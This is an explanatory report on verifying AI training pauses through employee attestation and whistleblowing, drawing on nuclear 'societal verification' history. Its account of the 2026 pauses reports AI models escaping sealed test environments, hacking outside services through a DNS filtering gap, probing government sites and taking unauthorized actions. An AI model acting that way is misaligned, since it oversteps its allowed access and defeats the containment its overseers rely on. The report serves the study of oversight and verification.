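# Employee attestation and whistleblowing as evidence that an AI training pause is being kept

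## What can a developer's staff reveal about whether a pause is being kept?

An AI training pause is a period in which a developer says it has stopped training its most capable models, or has stopped some stated kinds of training. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both announced such pauses in 2026, mostly for security reasons. OpenAI's models had got out of closed test environments, and Anthropic wanted to protect its next model from theft. Whether a company keeps its pause matters to its rivals as well as to the public. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI described its halt as a costly choice made without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards.

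Outsiders usually have only the developer's word that a pause is being kept. The developer's employees can know more, because some of them start the training runs, some maintain the computers, and others work close enough to notice when a large run begins. They are therefore possible witnesses, an idea with roots in arms control. An employee might sign an attestation, a statement that to the signer's knowledge the company has kept the pause. An employee might also become a whistleblower by deliberately reporting a suspected breach, inside the company or outside it. Inspectors might question staff. If nobody reports a breach, that may also be some evidence that the pause is being kept, though how much depends on what the staff could see and whether they would have spoken up.

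### What there is to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers build these models in stages, and a pause may apply to only one stage.

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data. Software compares each prediction with what came next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can last months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

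Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks involve running code or using online tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts the company's frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can combine a capable model with access to tools and networks.

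Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, during and after training. In internal use, the developer's employees use the model for their work before any customer sees it. Inference is running a model without changing its weights, whether for a test, an employee or a customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these activities into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

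An outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre at full power is pretraining a new model, answering customers' questions or testing the developer's defences. These activities can run on the same kinds of chips in the same buildings, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored. Before OpenAI restarted training in October, it used "a vast amount of computing power" on AI agents that searched for security holes in its training environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. New products don't show whether training has continued either, because a company can finish training a model before a pause and release it during the pause.

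Developers publish long documents about their models, but they write these themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped inference with frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and had then allowed workloads to resume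 one at a time. The announcement does not mention a halt to pretraining. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customers' products continued. On outside checks, OpenAI wrote only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

The next halt came within weeks. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been sealed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported the resulting pause on 26 September. Accounts of the cause differ. In KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the Associated Press placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI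 disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the 20 September escape.

This halt was wider than the one in August. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models and at least some internal inference, though only for models in development, not the products customers use. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company counted 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart, which puts the start on 20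 September. If the general halt began only on the 25th, as the AP's account suggests, it lasted about six days. Both versions could be true if OpenAI stopped some work at once and the rest later, but an outsider cannot tell.

No one outside the company confirmed the restart on the day it happened, either. For 22 days, frontier training was running again while the most recent public information was that it had stopped. Infocom reports that on 30 November, more than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the news site TechCrunch was still asking the company whether the pause continued. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review in 2026. But that review dealt with vulnerabilities, not with whether training had stopped, and the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times'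 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic announced a delay rather than a halt. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described steps the company had already taken. One was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced this announcement on the forum LessWrong. Amodei said the main reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

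Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month on 26 October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. Other work continued, and the company released two new models on 9 November.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. METR had people inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, but they left before the run was due to begin, and their report dealt with how fast AI capabilities were improving. Tech Trenches does accept that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems a fair reading. The prospectus gives outsiders some reason to believe in the delay, but almost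 none to believe in any particular date.

### Four kinds of evidence from staff

Employees at both companies could have supplied some of this missing information. How much they could have shown depends on how the evidence reaches people outside the companies.

A voluntary report is the form of staff evidence most likely to expose a breach that nobody suspected. If a developer is secretly doing training that its declared pause forbids, an engineer might report that a job of a certain size started on a certain cluster on a certain night. Others can check that claim, and if it is true, the company's statement that it had paused was false. Reports are much weaker evidence that a pause has held, because even if a thousand employees volunteer that they have seen nothing, a few dozen others may have carried out a covert run.

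Requiring an attestation gets an answer from people who would never volunteer one. If the manager who schedules Anthropic's large runs had to sign a statement that pretraining of the next model did not begin before a given date, the manager could sign truthfully, refuse, or knowingly sign a false statement. A refusal would itself be informative. The statement would cover only what the signer knows, however. A chief executive can sign for the whole company but may know only what subordinates have reported, whereas the manager knows the schedule at first hand and perhaps little else. Anthropic's stock-market filing is similar evidence, since a false statement in it also exposes the company to penalties. But the filing is about the business, and it gave investors little detail about the timing of the delay beyond "recently" and "for more than a month".

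An interviewer can choose both the topic and the witness. An inspector could ask several people separately what the chips were running in the second week of December, then compare their answers. This can support a claim of compliance better than a signed statement alone, because people telling a false story would have to keep their accounts consistent without knowing what their colleagues had said. Interviews also require someone with the authority to question staff. Embedded assessors come closest to having this authority today. They are outside evaluators whom a developer admits and allows to talk to staff, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have less than the employee-like access the companies promised.

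Outsiders mostly hear nothing from a developer's staff, and people already draw conclusions from that silence. Under the LessWrong post about Anthropic's delay, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether there was any way to know that the announcement was not "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that racing ahead under cover of such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle.

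Young's argument has some force against a covert run, provided that enough employees would know of the run, that they would recognise it as a breach, and that at least one would be willing and able to say so. It has hardly any force against Archimedes's suspicion, in which Anthropic presents an ordinary gap between two projects as a sacrifice. That involves no forbidden run, so an employee who knew about it might see nothing to report. An interviewer would learn more by asking about the original schedule.

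OpenAI's restart also suggests that staff can know about a change in training without outsiders hearing of it, which limits what their silence can show. Some employees must have known from 1 October that frontier training was under way again, but the press reported it three weeks later as the company's own disclosure. The case is only loosely comparable to a broken pause, because staff who believed that the new safeguards were in place had no wrongdoing to expose.

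### Why a narrow pause is harder to judge

None of the pauses of 2026 stopped all training, so an employee who came across a training job had not necessarily found a breach. An OpenAI engineer who saw RL running in early August could not have concluded much, since smaller runs were allowed. To spot a violation, the engineer would have had to know whether the model was one of the latest, whether the company meant to deploy it, and whether the run was a small one for checking safeguards or part of something larger. Few people in a big organisation are likely to know all of that about a run that isn't theirs. The halt on the "largest planned" run is also hard for staff to check, because only someone who knows the plan can tell which run is the largest.

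Anthropic's delay has a simpler boundary because it concerns the pretraining of one model, but an employee would still need to know which model counts as the next one and when preparatory experiments become the pretraining run. The company has also added a rule that is even harder for employees to check. Tech Trenches reports that when Anthropic finishes training a frontier-advancing model, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help build more capable successors, though it will use it for alignment, security and safety work in the meantime. Two researchers could run the same model on similar problems with only one of them breaking the rule, and a colleague watching both would need to know what each was trying to achieve to tell which one.

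Staff can more easily confirm that people were reassigned during a pause than that training stopped. In an earlier partial slowdown, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, starting in April, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Any of those people could truthfully say whether they had been reassigned and when they returned. Their statements would be decent evidence that the company had diverted effort, but much weaker evidence that training runs had stopped, because colleagues who weren't reassigned could have kept them going.

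Staff also find it harder to show a breach when the end of a pause depends on the developer's own judgment. If an OpenAI employee had noticed frontier RL running on 5 October and told a journalist, the report would have been accurate and would have contradicted what most outsiders then believed. It would not have shown a broken promise, because OpenAI had undertaken to wait only until it was confident in its safeguards, and by its own account it was by then. To find a breach, the employee would have needed to know whether the company's leaders were really confident in those safeguards. A developer could make its staff much more useful as witnesses by naming the models and kinds of training that a pause covers, and by announcing a restart on the day it happens.

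## Where does the idea of citizens as treaty verifiers come from?

The idea of relying on ordinary people to expose a secret breach comes from nuclear disarmament. From the 1940s onwards, scientists and lawyers who wanted governments to give up weapons had to consider that a government could announce it had stopped and carry on in secret, which is much the same problem that a training pause poses today. Inspectors couldn't search every building, but some of the government's own citizens would know. Societal verification means checking an agreement through reports from such citizens or workers, alongside official inspection.

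### From Szilard to Rotblat

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. In the late 1950s, two Americans independently worked it out as a proposal. Lewis Bohn described it in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, and Seymour Melman called it "inspection by the people" in his 1958 book *Inspection for Disarmament*. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn then wrote it into a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter, and Szilard returned to it in his 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*. When a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about the idea in 1960, he replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time.

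Interest soon faded. Bansak (2012) points out that reconnaissance satellites arrived in the same period and gave verification a new focus. Portnoy (1971) took up the idea again in *Arms Control Procedure* because satellites had limits. The United States and the Soviet Union were then developing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. A satellite could photograph such a missile but couldn't show how many warheads were inside. A data centre seen from outside poses the same problem during a pause. Portnoy thought that reports from citizens might give both sides enough extra assurance to agree on a ban.

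He also expected people to notice a violation earlier than instruments would. Satellites and seismic sensors detect weapons when a country tests or deploys them, while engineers and factory workers see the earlier research and production. Early warning leaves more time to respond, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later co-founded the Pugwash disarmament movement, introduced the term "societal verification" in a 1992 article in the journal *Security Dialogue*. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993), a version of the article published as a book chapter, explains why a world without nuclear weapons would need it. For other weapons, he wrote, governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective. But even a few hidden nuclear warheads could allow a state to blackmail the rest, and he doubted that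 technology alone would ever get close enough to certainty.

Rotblat assumed that hiding an arsenal would take many specialists, any of whom might talk. Portnoy had been less sure. He thought that neither superpower could build enough extra missiles to upset the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But under a total ban, he thought, a small group of scientists and politicians might put together three or four suitcase-sized warheads. This is a serious problem for Rotblat's argument, because he had a total ban in mind. A training pause has the same weakness, since staff are much more likely to notice a huge forbidden run than a small one.

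### How citizen reporting would work

Clark and Sohn's draft treaty required anyone who had information about a violation to report it immediately to a United Nations inspection service, and barred nations from penalising them for doing so. Rotblat wanted a similar clause in a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Reporting would then be both a right and a civic duty, and a citizen who gave military information to the international authority would be obeying the law instead of committing treason.

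Bohn wanted each government to make it a crime under its own laws to break the agreement or to hide knowledge of a breach from the international agency. Governments would have to publicise these laws at home, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. Portnoy doubted that such laws would achieve much, because people whose superiors contradicted the law would probably do nothing.

Citizens would also need a safe way to reach the agency. Bohn suggested telephone offices where people could call anonymously, so that wiretapping would not expose them. Szilard imagined offices where someone could walk in with their family, make a statement and receive asylum. The peace researcher Johan Galtung asked his colleagues to design a small radio transmitter for every household. Under another proposal, the agency would question prominent scientists and engineers at regular intervals instead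 of waiting for volunteers. Portnoy found all of these more intrusive than necessary and preferred the post. The agency could send test letters from different parts of a country and treat missing or opened letters as evidence of a violation.

The agency would then have to separate serious reports from mistaken ones. Portnoy took encouragement from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and had dismissed about 95 per cent of them without even asking the accused government to comment. Only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. For arms control he proposed three steps:

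1. A rival power would compare each report with its own intelligence and drop those that looked unfounded.
2. If a report still caused serious concern, the accused government would have to explain itself, if necessary by producing documents or admitting inspectors.
3. Sanctions would follow only if the government could neither show that it had complied nor correct the violation.

A citizen's report in this scheme is a reason to look more closely and need not be treated as proof. But Portnoy saw a danger in giving a rival so much influence, because a government might regard a demand for inspection as an excuse for spying. He therefore recommended that citizen reports at first only supplement other methods.

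The last element was protection for people who reported. Clark and Sohn provided for rewards, and for asylum for these people and their families. Szilard suggested a tax-free award of one million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false. Portnoy asked how anyone could deliver the reward, or guarantee the right to leave, if the government refused to cooperate, and nobody in this literature has given a good answer.

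Rotblat also proposed a method that would work without an informant inside a secret project. Scientists' organisations would keep a register of experts and watch for unexplained changes, such as a specialist moving jobs or ceasing to publish, a laboratory hiring more young engineers than its declared work required, or unusually large purchases of equipment. A similar register could help with AI. If a group of pretraining specialists disappeared from their usual projects during a pause, that would at least justify asking questions.

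### Why people would report their own government

Rotblat relied mainly on conscience and fear to motivate citizens. He argued that people knew a nuclear war might end civilisation and would do their utmost to prevent one. He was wary of paying people to report violations, since money might encourage false reports. Portnoy put more weight on national interest. If leaders and the media had persuaded citizens that the treaty made their own country safer, a patriotic person would have a reason to expose a violation. Portnoy also saw that the same patriotism could keep citizens quiet if they believed that circumstances had changed and their government was now right to cheat.

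Rotblat gave two replies to the charge that citizen reporting asks people to be disloyal. The first was that much of the stigma would disappear once national and international law approved of reporting. The second was that people already feel loyalty to a family, a town, a profession and a country at once, and the larger groups take precedence because they offer more security. Now that weapons threatened the whole species, he argued, loyalty to mankind should come above loyalty to the nation. He expected scientists to accept this first because their work already crossed borders.

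The legal reply is the stronger one, but changing the law would not make neighbours and colleagues forgive an informer. Rotblat knew how states treated people who put conscience first. His examples included the exile of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov and the long imprisonment of the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu. His moral reply assumed that governments trusted one another enough to abolish nuclear weapons, but a government that had decided to cheat would probably tell its citizens that this trust had since broken down.

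The main evidence that people would report violations is a 1958 opinion poll in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India. Clear majorities in all six countries favoured a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of the respondents in each said they would do so themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else (84 per cent against 69 per cent), but they made up only about 1.5 per cent of those polled. Portnoy pointed out that the poll asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons, so many respondents may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own government. Whatever the wording, it is also much easier to tell a pollster that one would report a crime of state than to report one.

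### From insiders to satellite pictures

Interest in societal verification revived in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. The main attempt to turn the idea into policy was *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by an expert group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had convened. The organisation credited several officials with shaping the project from the beginning, including Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior arms-control official at the US State Department.

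The group opened its report with an imaginary case in which people try to identify a new building without help from anyone who works inside it. A blogger posts a commercial satellite image of the building, which is in a country that has signed a treaty, and asks readers what it is. Satellite analysts, engineers and native speakers of the language piece together an answer, while government analysts search social media for photographs and ask suppliers whether anyone has tried to buy sensitive materials.

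The group deliberately redefined societal verification as the use by states and international organisations of information that individuals and expert communities generate. It rejected "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". Governments could observe what people already posted, or ask them to collect something new, for example by taking measurements with their phones. Gastelum's *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* likewise defines the term as the use of data produced by the public.

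This shift avoided some of the hardest legal problems but lost much of the original proposal's value. Photographs and posts can reveal a new building or a convoy of lorries, but they are much less likely to reveal the purpose of work inside an existing building, which an employee might know. Participants at a 2026 United Nations event, *Verification and Knowledge in a Nuclear Weapons World*, were still asking how far citizens could verify anything while states controlled the critical data, such as those on uranium enrichment (Bandarra, 2026). The loss would be greater for an AI pause, because a forbidden training run may not need a new building.

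### Reprisals, planted reports and the limits of transparency

The Nuclear Threat Initiative had good reasons to be cautious about relying on insiders. Under American espionage law, a person who passes on national defence information that could injure the country risks up to ten years in prison. Russia's 2012 treason law covers helping international organisations in activities against the country's security, and China defines state secrets very broadly. A treaty could require governments to protect people who report, but the group expected many potential witnesses to distrust that promise. It also thought an international witness protection programme would be necessary but extremely difficult to run.

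The group then concluded that any protection would have to exclude people who disclose classified information, because governments would never accept a treaty without that exception. This is probably realistic, but the exception comes close to defeating the original idea, since nearly all the people who know most about a secret weapons programme have access to classified information.

False reports are another danger. Rotblat feared ordinary hoaxes, but also that a government planning to cheat would flood the system with false alarms to discredit it. He proposed disregarding anonymous reports, investigating the person behind each named report before acting on it, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. Bohn, by contrast, had wanted anonymous reports to be accepted. Allowing anonymity protects frightened witnesses and brings in more reports, but makes planted stories harder to recognise. The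 internet has not solved the problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's group noted that after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, amateur investigators online identified several innocent people as suspects.

In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (2022), Sara Al-Sayed, who has worked on civil-society monitoring at Princeton, disputes the belief that greater transparency will almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger. In her view, states have co-opted today's monitoring by private groups, and it serves American and Western interests while doing little to reduce the danger. With Glaser and Mian, she has described how this happens. Most of the analysts and money are in the United States and Western Europe, so analysts tend to look at countries that Western governments already suspect. They publish pictures of something hidden, the press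 reports it, politicians call for an investigation, and the investigation raises questions that start the cycle again. In *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* (2024), Al-Sayed adds that private analysts are useful to governments because their findings can circulate publicly without exposing secret intelligence sources.

Her criticism applies mainly to outsiders who watch other people's countries. She and her co-authors think Rotblat's version was different because citizens would hold their own governments to account, which makes the critique partly an argument for going back to insiders. But her doubt about transparency applies to insiders too. If an employee truthfully revealed that one AI developer had broken a pause, the developer might stop, or its rivals might decide they no longer had a reason to hold back. The report would make everyone safer only if somebody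 was able and willing to make the developer comply.

### Has any treaty adopted it?

No arms-control treaty appears to have made citizen reporting a right and a duty the way Clark, Sohn and Rotblat proposed. The fullest text is a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts drafted in 1997 and revised in 2007. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted the revision to the United Nations, which circulated it as *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (United Nations, 2008). The model, which has only ever been a basis for discussion, would require individuals to report violations and give them a right to protection, including asylum. *Taking the Law Seriously* (Weiss, 2011), by one of the model's original drafters, calls citizen reporting a novel contribution to disarmament practice.

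The idea came closer to adoption in 2017, when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Mian, Glaser and their colleague Tamara Patton proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would have provided for societal verification and protected people who took part, but the negotiators did not agree to it. Ibrahim (2013), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already explains "to an extent" how societal verification would contribute, but the treaty places no duty on citizens to report.

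Some parts of the mechanism do have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to pass criminal laws that bind their own citizens, so a treaty can require changes to national law, as Bohn wanted. Outside arms control, governments have been more willing to support people who report wrongdoing. The parties to the UN Convention against Corruption have passed a resolution on protecting them, and *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, gives countries practical guidance on the laws they need. The main obstacle in arms control therefore seems to be military secrecy, not the idea of an international rule about whistleblowers.

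### When the reporter is an employee

Several of these difficulties are smaller when the person reporting works for a company. An AI developer can fire employees or sue them, but it can't charge them with treason or close the border. Employees can also turn to the government of the country where the company operates, which is nearer than an international agency and can protect witnesses, demand records and send in inspectors. Clark and Sohn had to offer asylum because the government a citizen accused would also control the police and the courts.

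An employee would also find it easier to recognise a violation. Portnoy worried that workers who made rocket parts might not know what they were building, and he wanted the international authority to advertise the telltale signs in technical journals. An engineer at an AI developer already knows what a large training run looks like, even if the terms of the pause are unclear. But Bohn and Melman could count on a whole population, while a developer employs far fewer people and chooses which of them to trust with a sensitive project.

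Loyalty to an employer is usually weaker than loyalty to a country, since people choose their employers and often change them. Rotblat's appeal to mankind may therefore persuade an AI researcher more easily than it would have persuaded a weapons scientist. But if managers tell staff that a pause will hand the lead to a foreign rival, some could still stay silent out of national loyalty.

The employee has no treaty to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic declared their 2026 pauses themselves and set the terms, so an engineer who revealed a covert training run would have exposed a broken promise but not a breach of international law. The engineer would have had no treaty duty to speak and no international authority to report to. Rotblat had counted on both the duty and the authority to turn an act of disloyalty into an ordinary civic obligation.

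The advantages of working for a company could also disappear if the government wanted the covert training run, for instance as part of a classified military project. Secrecy laws would then apply to the employee, and the government that should have protected them would have reason to keep the run hidden.

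## How many people would a covert frontier run need?

The number depends mostly on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning on an existing model might need about a dozen people who know what the run is for. Pretraining a new frontier model would probably need about 60, with nearly 200 more close enough to notice that something was happening. These are rough estimates because a successful secret run leaves no public staff list, but openly declared projects give some idea of the range.

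The number of people who know a run's purpose matters as much as the total number involved. Someone who knows the purpose can compare it with the terms of the pause and report a breach, but a technician who replaces a failed chip sees only that a cluster is busy, which proves little during a partial pause.

### The jobs in a training run

Someone senior has to authorise the run. In a company that has publicly declared a pause, that probably means the chief executive or the head of research, and perhaps two or three others. A team could in principle do the run without its leaders' knowledge, but it would have to hide its use of chips from its managers.

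Frontier developers rarely have many chips to spare, so whoever allocates them would have to take some from another project to supply a covert frontier run. The allocator and the teams that lose chips might be given a false reason, but those teams would notice the loss. A small run, however, could fit within one team's usual share of chips.

Data staff prepare the training material. For pretraining, they collect, filter and deduplicate text. For reinforcement learning, they write the tasks and the scoring programs. They can finish most of this work before a pause begins, and the developer doesn't have to tell them whether the material was used later.

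The engineers who write and run the training code are the hardest people to hide a run from. They set the size of the model, watch how quickly its errors fall and restart the run when it crashes. A larger group keeps the cluster working. Many work in shifts, and some may work for a cloud company that owns the building. They see power use and broken parts, but seldom need to know what the chips are computing.

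Evaluators then test the trained model. A developer could give it to them under a false name, but they would soon suspect it was new if it beat every model they knew. They might still believe the developer had finished training it before the pause.

Security staff control access to the model's weights and can read the logs of who used them. Finance staff see the bills, but whether they would notice a covert run depends heavily on its size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that followed. A frontier developer could hide an extra $2 million among its ordinary experiments, but it would have to explain an extra $200 million.

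A training run small enough that few people would notice it could still produce a substantially better model. According to Epoch AI, methods for training "reasoning models", which developers worked out around September 2024, made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. But the largest frontier reinforcement learning runs, such as the one OpenAI held back in August 2026, may involve nearly as many people as pretraining.

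### What contributor lists can show

Developers used to publish fairly detailed credits. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 31 authors. It credits seven of them with building the large models and the training infrastructure, and two with collecting and filtering the data. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* named well over 200 people. It listed fewer than 20 as core contributors to pretraining, with jobs such as leading work on hardware correctness or on keeping the system running. Under another heading, "training run babysitting", it credited people who watched the run and dealt with problems.

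The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. Its January 2025 paper on R1 lists nearly 200 names, but fewer than 20 are core contributors. By contrast, Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people.

A covert run would not need 3,000 people. Companies publish contributor lists to give credit, so they include staff who worked on earlier research, safety testing, images and sound, or the finished product. Some contributors may have left before the main run began. The lists also cover projects that may have lasted years, while a covert run only has to involve the people the developer needs during the pause.

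But contributor lists usually omit the executive who approved the budget, the accountant who paid for the chips and the technicians in a data centre that another company owns. OpenAI's GPT-4 report thanks Microsoft for designing and managing infrastructure without naming everyone at Microsoft who did it. The lists are therefore better evidence of how many people must know the purpose of a run than of how many might notice it. The core groups are the most useful part, and they suggest that fewer than 20 people can lead the technical work even on a major model.

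### Why repeating a run takes fewer people

In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded discussion between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three members of the GPT-4.5 team. Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company had since learned. Alex Paino, who had led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had needed "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to a quotation in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording.

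Paino's guess is plausible but easy to overinterpret. He was talking about a team that already had OpenAI's chips, software and data, and he probably wasn't counting the people who ran or paid for the data centre. GPT-4 was also two years old by then, and a secret copy of it would hardly have mattered to a pause on frontier training in 2026.

A run that repeats a known recipe needs fewer people because the code already contains most of the difficult decisions. The team knows which data mixture works, how large to make each part of the model and what a healthy run looks like. None of this was settled for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's team started preparing about a year before training and ran smaller trials to find out which improvements would still help at full size. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the company could not have trained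 it on exactly the same software and hardware stack as GPT-4.

Larger clusters also fail in new ways. The GPT-4.5 team started its training run with known problems unsolved, and had many hardware failures early on, before it understood the new machines. One bug produced several symptoms that seemed unrelated. The cause was a fault in a simple summing function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, that appeared only in a rarely used part of the code. When the engineers had voted on the likely cause, this one received the fewest votes.

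A developer planning a secret run can choose a small crew at the start, but it can't know which experts it will need when something breaks. Every specialist who helps diagnose a fault needs some information about the run. One might see only a fragment of code, but another trying to explain why a model has stopped improving would probably have to know that a model was in training.

The hardest case to judge falls between a copy and a wholly new model. During a pause, a developer might reuse its latest training recipe with better data and a longer run, on a cluster its engineers already understand. That could produce a new frontier model with far fewer people than GPT-4.5 needed. Staff could also have done much of the preparation lawfully before the pause, and they would not need to know that the run went ahead.

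### AI agents and the number of witnesses

All of these examples come from a time when people wrote most of the code, and that has changed quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was doing, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. It was not yet fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. At any given time, the company's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 agents, which are copies of the model working on tasks by themselves.

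Anthropic produced these figures itself, with help from its own model. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled a fifth of the activity each week in July, and a Claude-based agent classified 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

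Even if the figures are right, they don't show how many employees a run could do without. Suppose a training team has 40 engineers. If agents simply replaced the share of work they lead, the team would need about 30. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports another Anthropic figure, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If productivity had risen as much, a team of 40 could shrink to five, but Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Twenty is a reasonable middle figure, though nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence.

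Agents can also do some of the research that comes before a run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap on a research task in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. Spending of that size would hardly show in the accounts, and one person could supervise the work.

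AI agents would reduce the number of people needed for other jobs by less. An agent can write training code but can't replace a broken cable, and a company's leaders are unlikely to let an agent decide whether to break a public promise. The people who remain would also tend to be senior, trusted and close to the decision, which may make them less likely to talk than the engineers the agents replaced.

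In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the number of people whose skills matter to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, which is small enough that something like Rotblat's register of specialists might be practical. But this approach depends on human experts being necessary. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips. The early stages may not need many, though testing ideas at full scale takes far more. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two well-known models, which found that developers could have worked out around half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, a standard AI chip.

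Agents leave records, which could partly make up for the missing witnesses. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens, and a second system reviews the activity afterwards. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. An inspector who could read the logs might learn more about a run from them than from the engineer supervising it. But the developer controls the logs, and a person would still have to decide to disclose them to a journalist.

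### Would an agent refuse, or report the run?

An agent could perhaps do something similar if its developer had trained it to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that countries agree on rules for how their models behave, including a rule that a model will not help violate international treaties. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check that a developer had trained its model this way.

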